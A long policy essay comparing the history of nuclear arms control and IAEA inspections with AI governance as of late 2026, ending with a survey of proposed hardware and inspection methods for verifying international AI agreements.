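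Keepin's programme transferred skills directly from making bombs to controlling them. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, said in 1969 that its work on weapons had left it with a "profound concern" that nobody should ever use them in anger. The programme also taught inspectors. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory (2017) presentation, every IAEA inspector since 1980 had trained at the laboratory.

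West Germany also contributed. A research centre at Karlsruhe supplied much of the analysis behind the strategic points, which suited the country because it wanted fewer inspectors walking around its factories. The agency held its first training course for inspectors in 1969 and finished building its own analytical laboratory, near Vienna, in 1975. It took most of the 1960s and 1970s to turn a bookkeeping idea into a working profession, though the agency had few plants to inspect for much of that time.

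### Iraq's other buildings

By the late 1970s, experts were arguing about whether the agency could account for the plutonium in a large German or Japanese reprocessing plant. In the IAEA Bulletin, Fischer calls this preoccupation "mufomania", after the initials of "material unaccounted for". He thinks it distracted people from the more likely danger that a government would leave its declared plants alone and build secret ones.

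Iraq's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972, and inspectors came twice a year to check the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. On routine visits they had no right to enter the site's more than 80 other buildings, some of which housed central parts of a nuclear weapons programme. A high bank of earth hid much of the site from the area where the inspectors worked.

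After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors gained the right to go anywhere in the country without notice, and the United States told them where to look. In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of a site, but the inspectors saw lorries carrying equipment away. The lorries held parts of machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and abandoned as inefficient. In September another team seized documents and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days.

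The inspectors found three separate programmes to enrich uranium and evidence of work on a bomb design. Rolf Ekeus, who led the United Nations commission on Iraq's weapons, estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. A group of American, Russian, British and French weapon designers studied the documents in 1992 and thought Iraq had been at least three years from a crude weapon. These estimates are compatible because a government that has enough uranium still has to build a working weapon.

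Iraq's declared material was all accounted for, and its secret programme had used none of it. But the agency had also been careless with the declared material. It decided how often to inspect Iraq's two reactors by considering each one separately. Neither held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but the two together did. Documents that Iraq handed over in 1995 showed that it had planned to seize the fuel from both reactors just after an inspection and build a single weapon. Inspectors might not have noticed for six months.

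Fischer writes that he and his colleagues speculated about secret plants in the 1960s, but they regarded finding them as a job for intelligence agencies and saw no chance that governments would let inspectors roam freely. As one of the officials involved, he had reason to present the failure as a political one. But the 1971 rules support him, because they allow "special inspections" elsewhere in a country if the agency cannot otherwise do its job. The agency had never used this power at an undeclared site before the war. Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had a similar problem, because the most serious evasion took place beyond their reach.

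### How chemistry contradicted North Korea

In July 1991 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told the board that to find secret plants it would need information from national intelligence agencies, access to suspect sites at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council, all of which North Korea soon tested.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, almost five years late. The next month it declared its nuclear material and plants. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

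The agency's laboratories could check that story by dating the plutonium. About 5 per cent of one isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium each year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when North Korea separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations instead of one, and the waste that North Korea provided did not match the plutonium. North Korea had therefore probably separated more than it admitted, but the analysis could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

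American satellite photographs showed two structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste, with trees and other camouflage around them. Samples from the waste might have settled the question. North Korea said the structures were military buildings and refused to let inspectors in. Blix demanded a special inspection, and in February 1993 the board backed him. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

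The Security Council responded by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its main reactor in a way that destroyed most of the evidence of the reactor's history. That October the United States promised it two modern power reactors and oil if it froze and later dismantled its own plants. Under the agreement, inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the waste stores. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

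This was far better detective work than the agency had managed in Iraq. Inspectors had used a few samples to expose a false declaration within months. Fischer, writing in 1997, thought the American deal might be justified if it ended the weapons programme. The deal only delayed the programme, and the agency had no way to force a determined government to give inspectors access.

### The Additional Protocol

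Inspectors had been checking whether a government's declaration was correct. In 1993 the agency set out to rebuild its system so that they would also check whether it was complete. They got practice in South Africa, which had secretly built and scrapped a few bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. The government opened its records so that inspectors could reconstruct how much uranium it had enriched.

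The board adopted some changes in 1995 under its existing powers. Inspectors could now wipe surfaces in and around a plant and send the cloths to a laboratory. Enrichment plants release tiny particles that are hard to clean away, and a single particle can show that someone has enriched uranium further than the government admits.

Other changes needed new legal authority. After 55 meetings, a committee finished the Additional Protocol, which the board approved on 15 May 1997. A government that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if the factories hold no uranium. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, often with a day's notice. At Tuwaitha, this would have given them the right to enter the other 80 buildings.

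European governments had worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, so the protocol lets plant operators shield sensitive equipment during visits. The main political limit is that each country decides whether to accept the protocol. The agency was also short of money because members had long refused to let its budget grow in real terms, and one aim of the reform was to spend less time on ordinary power stations. In recent years the agency has had about 350 inspectors for the whole world, according to Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte!*.

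Baker finds that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, while the system with the Additional Protocol has no known major failures. This comparison probably exaggerates the new system's advantage. A government planning a secret plant has a good reason to refuse the protocol, so the countries that accept it may have less to hide.

### Iran since the bombing

Iran's case shows that inspectors can learn a lot when they have access and quickly lose track when they don't. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and wipe samples the next year showed traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted unusually close monitoring, including under the Additional Protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February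 2021.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. New attacks hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, though they did visit the Bushehr power station in September.

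Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that in November Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran may have other motives, but it has some reason to fear that an inspector's report could help somebody choose targets. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

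The agency is particularly worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began, and they have still never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern.

EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium as 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. This uranium was enriched to 60 per cent, so it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's accounts now lack a closing figure to compare with that opening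 stock. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the missing uranium is under the rubble or somewhere else.

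## Did the experts change what governments did, and what did their late start cost?

IAEA inspectors needed only months to expose North Korea's false declaration, but they could not make its government open the waste stores. Expertise reduces danger only if somebody with power acts on it. Adler believes American leaders did act on it, and that a small community of arms controllers made the 1972 treaty on missile defence possible. Other scholars credit the balance of power, public protest or fear, and some think the experts mainly helped leaders justify what they already wanted. All of these may have contributed, but some decisions fit one explanation much better than the others.

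### Explaining the test ban

Adler presents his account in *The emergence of cooperation* as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that what states do depends mainly on the distribution of power among them. Realism offers a good explanation for the 1972 arms agreements, because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles by about 1970 and could accept limits without accepting inferiority. But parity cannot explain the 1963 test ban, which was signed when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

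The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the test ban better. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months their governments had agreed on the hotline and signed the test ban, which they had discussed for nearly five years without success. But fear of war does not explain why they chose to ban nuclear tests, since testing had not caused the crisis.

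Protest helps explain that choice. Drawing on his earlier research into American protest movements, Knopf (2018) finds in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that Eisenhower preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, to a test ban. Protest against fallout, at home and abroad, led his administration to give nuclear testing priority in any arms talks. According to the National Security Archive, the American negotiating position reflected concerns about world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of the bomb.

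Knopf also finds that protesters had little influence over details once serious negotiations began. Scientists had more, since the treaty's line between banned and permitted tests depended on what each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Experts therefore probably did more to determine what the treaty covered than to bring it about.

Officials could use even technical advice to support a decision they already favoured. In *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*, McCloy passed on an expert panel's report about monitoring tests and wrote that it "buttresses" the conclusion that the United States should make a vigorous new attempt at a treaty. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that strategists' ideas mostly gave politicians a way to explain and defend choices they had made for other reasons.

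If Kuklick is right, experts should rarely have overturned a decision that officials had already made. The air-base study is a clear exception. The Air Force did not want to hear that its overseas bases were dangerous, but it changed its plans. Warhead locks are another exception, because the government adopted them even though many officers feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working in wartime. In both cases, however, the experts offered one government a cheap improvement to forces it intended to keep, and it did not have to give up anything it valued.

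### Scientists who worked across borders

Evangelista claims more influence for scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which follows their contacts across the Cold War divide. Some of his best evidence comes from the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 for about a year and a half, although the United States kept testing. In 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and knew the American scientists, had promoted the idea.

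A realist would not expect a country to stop testing while its rival continued. Gorbachev may have wanted good publicity or lower military spending, but neither required him to let foreigners take measurements beside a secret test site. His decision to allow the seismometers is therefore better evidence of scientists' influence than the testing halt.

Evangelista and Adler disagree about when Soviet leaders accepted that neither side could escape destruction in a nuclear war. Adler thinks the idea had reached them before the missile defence treaty of 1972. Milne (2017) points out in *Hope Springs Eternal* that Evangelista places the change under Gorbachev. If Evangelista is right, Soviet leaders signed the treaty without accepting the theory behind it, and Adler's main case is weaker than it looks.

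Experts may also have more influence when governments are confused. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on nuclear cooperation after the Soviet collapse, finds that American and Russian scientists helped define their countries' interests in the chaotic early 1990s. Many of them already knew each other from the Cold War, which was one of the main reasons for the cooperation programmes' early success. Their influence faded as Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests divided the group.

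### Why did the 1972 agreements leave out multiple warheads?

According to arms control theory, missile defences and missiles with several accurate warheads were both dangerous, because either could make striking first more attractive. If the theory had driven American policy, the government should have tried hard to limit both. In 1972 it limited defences but not multiple warheads.

The United States first tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads in August 1968. Many scientists urged a halt before the tests were complete. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend new deployments of strategic weapons, but the first of the new missiles entered service that June. In the negotiations, the United States proposed a ban on these missiles that required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was sure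 to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that would have let it continue testing and catch up. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the first half of the 1970s, and the Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles within a few years.

Missile defence and multiple warheads differed in ways that had little to do with stability. Missile defence was expensive and might not work, people living near the proposed sites were angry about it, and it had only a one-vote majority in the Senate. Multiple warheads worked and were a cheap way to hit more targets, and the United States was several years ahead in developing them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later regretted not having thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

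Verification was also an obstacle, because satellites could not count warheads. Each country could still watch the other's test flights from outside its territory, so they could have monitored a ban on those flights if it had come early enough, but the Americans had finished testing by 1972.

This seriously weakens the view that experts decided policy, but it does not prove their ideas were useless. Self-interest alone could have led both governments to abandon defences that did not work, without a treaty. But the treaty also barred them from building better ones later, and the case for that ban depends on the counterintuitive idea that a country can be safer if it cannot defend itself. Experts seem to have given leaders a good reason to accept a restraint that was already becoming attractive.

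### War plans that took little notice of the theory

The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, which took effect in 1961, was far from what the theorists had recommended. With enough warning, American forces would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies in Eastern Europe. China would have been a target even if it had stayed out of the war. Schelling and others at RAND had argued for holding some weapons back and sparing cities at first, so that the enemy would still have something to lose and therefore a reason to stop. RAND analysts helped rewrite the guidance in 1961 to give the president more options, but the attacks that officers planned under it remained enormous.

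In *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, Rovner finds the same gap in American policy generally. If leaders had accepted Brodie's conclusion that nuclear weapons could only deter, they would have settled for a small arsenal and not wasted money on defences. Instead they paid for more accurate warheads and better intelligence, which might let them destroy Soviet forces at the start of a war. In 1955 Eisenhower suggested that the United States could use nuclear weapons like "a bullet or anything else."

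Milne reaches a similar conclusion about both superpowers from archival evidence. Each had the technical means for a lasting balance by the early to mid-1960s, but neither side's officials ever firmly agreed that it would last. Both kept trying to escape it by building new forces or changing their strategy.

But Rovner also finds that leaders repeatedly stepped back in crises, whatever their personality or kind of government, and that they were shocked when they saw what the war plans would do. This restraint mattered most, and deterrence theory predicts it. But leaders who rejected the theory in peacetime and held back in a crisis were probably responding to the expected destruction itself. Experts may have helped by describing that destruction. Knopf argues that leaders have to learn what the weapons can do, and that the same facts can lead some to seek abolition and others to seek superiority.

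### The missile gap

Experts could also influence governments when they were wrong. In the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959. With that many missiles, the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Gaither Committee had warned Eisenhower of this danger in November 1957.

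*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws on the memoirs of the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, describes how this fear affected the people working on the problem. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer at RAND. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join its generous retirement plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the missile gap did not exist. Ellsberg recalls that analysts had found only four Soviet missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had claimed to be producing missiles "like sausages", but he had decided against a rapid build-up. Ellsberg thought this undermined RAND's picture of Soviet aims, because a government planning to win by surprise attack would not have passed up its one opportunity to prepare for it.

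RAND's researchers had built years of work on the estimates, though they had not invented them. They were used to asking what the Soviet Union could do, so they did not foresee that it might choose to do much less. The US government had made almost the same mistake a few years earlier. From 1954 to 1957, official estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the bomber that had caused most of the alarm.

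*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the missile scare brought American missiles forward by around five years. That is probably an overestimate, because Eisenhower had given the long-range missile programme top priority in 1955, two years before the Gaither report. The scare may have had more effect on the number of missiles. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap was imaginary, partly to satisfy Congress.

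Correcting the error was also risky. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told Moscow in a speech that the Americans knew how few long-range missiles it had. The essay links the speech to the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, but Khrushchev had announced that test before Gilpatric spoke. A link to the Cuban missile crisis is more plausible, because putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to make up for the shortage.

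An earlier start might not have prevented this mistake. There were more trained strategists in the late 1950s than ever before, and many of them believed in the missile gap until photographs showed that it did not exist.

### Counting the delay

The table shows how many years after 1945 each of five advances came and how large the arsenals were at the time. The American numbers are official, and the others are estimates by outside researchers.

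| Advance | Year | Years after 1945 | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND finishes the air-base study | 1954 | 9 | about 1,700 | about 150 |
| The IAEA opens | 1957 | 12 | about 5,500 | about 650 |
| Arms control theory appears in print | 1960–61 | 15–16 | 18,600 to 22,200 | 1,600 to 2,500 |
| Kennedy orders warhead locks | 1962 | 17 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
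| The Additional Protocol extends safeguards to undeclared sites | 1997 | 52 | about 10,900 | more than 20,000 |

The two superpowers thus had more than 20,000 warheads by the time the main books on arms control came out. They would probably have built many of these warheads even if the theory had appeared in 1950, since they kept adding to their arsenals after reading it. The American stockpile grew until 1967, when it passed 31,000, and the Soviet one reached roughly 40,000 in the 1980s.

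Counting from 1945 also exaggerates some of the delays. Until the mid-1950s, crews usually kept the fissile core of an American bomb apart from the rest, which gave much of the protection a lock would. Weapons with the core sealed inside came into service around 1957, so the delay that mattered for locks was closer to five years than seventeen.

Those years were dangerous all the same. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. It contained no fissile core, but its ordinary explosives went off, wrecked a house and injured several people. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. As it fell, one of the bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

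Coded locks stop people from using a weapon without permission, so they would not necessarily have made the Goldsboro bomb safer. A different set of devices keeps stray electricity away from the detonators in a crash or fire, and the first weapons with the full system entered service only in the late 1970s. By then, bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents had scattered plutonium.

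The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear explosion, the chance of having none would have been about one in five (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). The real risks varied widely, and some of the weapons had no nuclear core, but the record is compatible with a risk nobody would have knowingly accepted.

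### A hydrogen bomb test that might have waited

The clearest candidate for a missed chance came in 1952, before arms control was an organised field. That April the State Department appointed a five-member panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Vannevar Bush. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record a long discussion of troop numbers and the Korean War on 6 May, after which Allen Dulles of the CIA suggested letting a neutral commission inspect one factory in each country. Bush then casually raised what became the panel's best-known idea, that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same.

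Bush's idea needed no inspectors, because each country could detect a large test from outside. The Americans would learn whether the Soviet government kept its word, at little risk to themselves. Bush said he meant the idea only as an illustration. John Ferguson, an official, objected that it would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first. The United States had insisted strongly on inspection since the Baruch Plan, so an agreement that didn't need it was awkward.

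Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had come close to the same idea in October 1949, while advising the Atomic Energy Commission on whether to develop the weapon. They proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy found no record that anybody asked them to elaborate. The committee that advised Truman met only twice and produced no study of the proposal. In a seven-minute meeting with its members in January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the programme.

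The 1952 panel did develop the argument. By early September it had submitted a paper in favour of postponing the first test, scheduled for 1 November. A successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and make their government hurry. The United States and its allies also had more large cities to lose than the Soviet Union did. The United States could wait, because it had about 840 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 50.

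Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, thought the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that outside monitoring would always be good enough. In October Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, rejected the panel's proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima and destroyed the island where it took place.

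Thomas Murray, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, had instead suggested testing first in *Memorandum for the National Security Council* (Murray, 1952). He wanted to announce a successful test and offer new talks on international control at the same time. But Bundy points out that a test ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it came before the first test.

Bundy had been the panel's secretary and had helped draft its final report, so he was not a detached witness. He does not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks it unlikely. The Soviet Union tested a weapon partly powered by fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, using its own scientists' work.

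The proposal also didn't settle which tests the ban would cover. Negotiators would have had to define this, because two American tests in 1951 had already involved small fusion reactions. A few physicists and diplomats could probably have drafted a workable definition in months, but no office in Washington had that job in 1952.

Asking would have done little harm to the United States. Bundy accepts an argument by the physicist Herbert York that the country could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. The political damage to a president who then looked unprepared would have been much greater. But the public might have been more patient than officials feared. In a poll in March 1950, 68 per cent of Americans wanted to seek international control before going ahead with the bomb and 23 per cent did not, although most expected the attempt to fail.

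The later failure to limit multiple warheads makes it doubtful that a mature field of experts would have saved the 1952 proposal. In both cases a ban on tests would have needed no inspectors and had to come before one side finished testing. By 1969 the United States had an arms control agency, professors who specialised in the subject and an open debate, and it still went ahead with multiple warheads. But experts did get the 1969 proposal a public hearing and a place in negotiations with Moscow. In 1952 the United States never proposed a ban to Moscow, and better preparation might at least have changed that.

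### Why survival is weak evidence

The world may have survived these delays largely through luck, so its survival doesn't show that expertise arrived in time. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, and luck may have mattered a great deal even if the true chance was much lower.

At the height of that crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some of the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Strategic reasoning played a clearer part in 1983, when Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a war with only five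 missiles.

In January 1953, the final report of Oppenheimer's panel predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs to ruin each other, and that statesmen would have "to decide against rash action not just once, but every time." If leaders have a 95 per cent chance of handling each crisis safely, they have only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten crises safely (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

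Suppose one historian thinks experts kept the risk of nuclear war down to 0.1 per cent a year, while another thinks it was 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years is about 92 per cent on the first view and 44 per cent on the second. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, but avoiding it for that long is only about twice as likely if the first historian is right.

The absence of nuclear war is also hard to interpret because only survivors can study the record. In the extreme case where a war would have killed everybody who might later write about it, every historian would find a history without one, however dangerous the period had been. A war in 1962 would probably have left historians alive in some countries, so the absence of war is still some evidence about how dangerous the period was. But it is very little evidence about whether experts were responsible.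 Particular changes, such as moving the bombers or fitting locks, are better evidence because historians can see what the experts recommended and which danger each change reduced.

### Which delays were avoidable?

Arms control theory was probably the easiest advance to speed up. It needed little data, and Brodie already had most of the premises in 1946. A group like the Harvard-MIT seminar could have started ten years earlier if somebody had funded it and given its members access to the necessary secrets. An earlier start might have produced a more modest proposal after the Baruch Plan failed. According to a New York Review of Books review of Bundy's later book, nobody seriously considered letting the Soviet Union make bombs while limiting how many each side could have and how they could be used.

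Starting research on accidents sooner would probably have been more valuable than starting the air-base study sooner, since the Soviet Union had few bombs until the mid-1950s. Engineers did not need a theory of deterrence or a treaty to ask what would happen to a bomb in a burning aircraft, and they could have tested many of the parts without a nuclear explosion.

Seismologists were partly waiting for data, because they had no underground nuclear explosion to study before 1957. But a government that expected to need a test ban could have paid for better instruments and experiments with ordinary explosives in the early 1950s. Finding the surface-wave method a few years before 1963 would have weakened the argument for on-site inspections, though it would not have changed the minds of American military chiefs who wanted to keep testing.

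The IAEA was late to search for secret plants mainly because of politics, as member governments were unwilling to give inspectors wider access until after the discoveries in Iraq. But more study could have caught simpler mistakes that didn't require a new treaty to correct, such as the failure to add up the fuel in Iraq's two reactors.

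## How prepared is AI governance compared with nuclear governance in 1945?

By most measures, AI governance in December 2026 is better prepared than nuclear governance was in August 1945. More people work on it, they can publish most of what they find, and they have begun to test ways of verifying compliance with an agreement. But private companies own most of the technology, and outsiders usually get access to it on terms the companies set.

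| | Nuclear weapons, August 1945 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A few dozen insiders, nearly all with other work | More than 1,000 full-time, by a 2025 estimate |
| Institutions | None devoted to control | Government institutes, private evaluators, a UN scientific panel |
| Methods | Proposals to ration ore and account for uranium | Satellite searches, tests on single chips, many designs |
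| Access | Governments owned the technology and kept it secret | Companies own it; outsiders can study published research and released models |
| Legal authority | Wartime powers, no atomic energy law | Some binding laws, no international inspectors |

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers and 500 people in governance and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese added up the staff of known organisations, so the totals are rough, and they are now more than a year old.

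Few of these people seem to work on verification, the part of AI governance closest to arms control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements that set out concrete checks in some detail.

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and they have tested new models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. Private evaluators also need developers' consent. In 2026 Anthropic gave internal data to METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. IAEA inspectors also keep secrets, but they work under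 agreements that give them a right to see the material.

The American government had better access to information about its bomb project in 1945 than governments now have about AI. It owned the project and could question anybody in it, although it knew little about Soviet work. Governments today have to get similar information from companies, and some have passed laws to do so. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites binding rules in China, the European Union and California. The European law lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre in China or the United States.

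Diplomacy has also started earlier for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Before Hiroshima, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. China and the United States already have a formal AI dialogue and are working on an emergency channel for AI incidents (Brookings, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). The comparable nuclear hotline came eighteen years after the bomb. In November 2026 the two presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work.

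### Baker's case for qualified optimism

In a 2023 study, Baker used the record of nuclear inspection to examine how hard it would be to verify an AI treaty. Baker considered one kind of rule, on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, and one way to check compliance, using mechanisms built into the chips. A chip might, for example, keep a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving evidence.

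Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear verification system faced one at least as hard, and governments adopted that system and it worked. By this standard, Baker thinks three main difficulties could become manageable:

- **Secrecy.** Companies would fear that inspectors might steal their models. But nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. If inspectors could check chips without seeing the models, the remaining worry would be one that governments have accepted before.
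- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. This assumes that ordinary consumer chips offer no way around the rules.
- **Law and habit.** Governments accepted strict nuclear inspections only after living with weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

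Baker therefore recommends that engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and that governments set up a limited inspection system with powers they can easily extend.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it compares each difficulty with the nuclear system that handled it best. The superpowers revealed their missile bases to each other, but they did not let inspectors into every factory that might make a missile part. An AI treaty might need several of these concessions at once. Baker also concedes that governments are probably less willing to pay for AI inspections than for nuclear ones, since they have usually given AI security a lower priority. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which such a treaty would cover.

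The advice to start small has the best historical support, but following it may be slow. The IAEA took 36 years to get from its first general rules to the Additional Protocol, and it needed the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program to finish.

### What researchers have built since

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four main tasks. Inspectors must check that a company's declared work is what the company says it is, that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres. The paper describes six ways to do this, three using people and three using hardware. These are largely independent, so a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others. The table adds two methods that help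 to find chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain reliability |
| Satellite searches | Large hidden data centres | Works on large sites that nobody has disguised |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips that go missing | Looks feasible, but no international system exists |
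| Power sensors | Undeclared training | Tested on single chips |
| Devices on network cables | Undeclared data entering or leaving | Detailed designs |
| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Some features are common; treaty-grade versions are unfinished |

Power sensors have made the clearest progress. Chips draw current in different patterns when training a model than when running a finished one, so they leave a physical trace while they are running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argued that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computing, which may be true after the work is finished.

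In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one advanced Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings as the chip trained AI models, ran finished ones and did unrelated work. A program trained on these recordings could tell the three kinds of work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

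They then disguised the training in four ways. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, without having seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98 per cent of the time after they added a rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so anyone using them to cheat would need more time or more chips.

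The probe has an advantage over the power readings that chips already report, because an inspector can own the probe. Software under the company's control supplies the chips' readings, and a dishonest company could replace them with old ones.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). The monitor is trained only on examples of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't need to guess how someone might cheat. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

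That rate is excellent for one chip, but a large data centre might have 100,000. If each gave false alarms independently at the same rate, inspectors would receive

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

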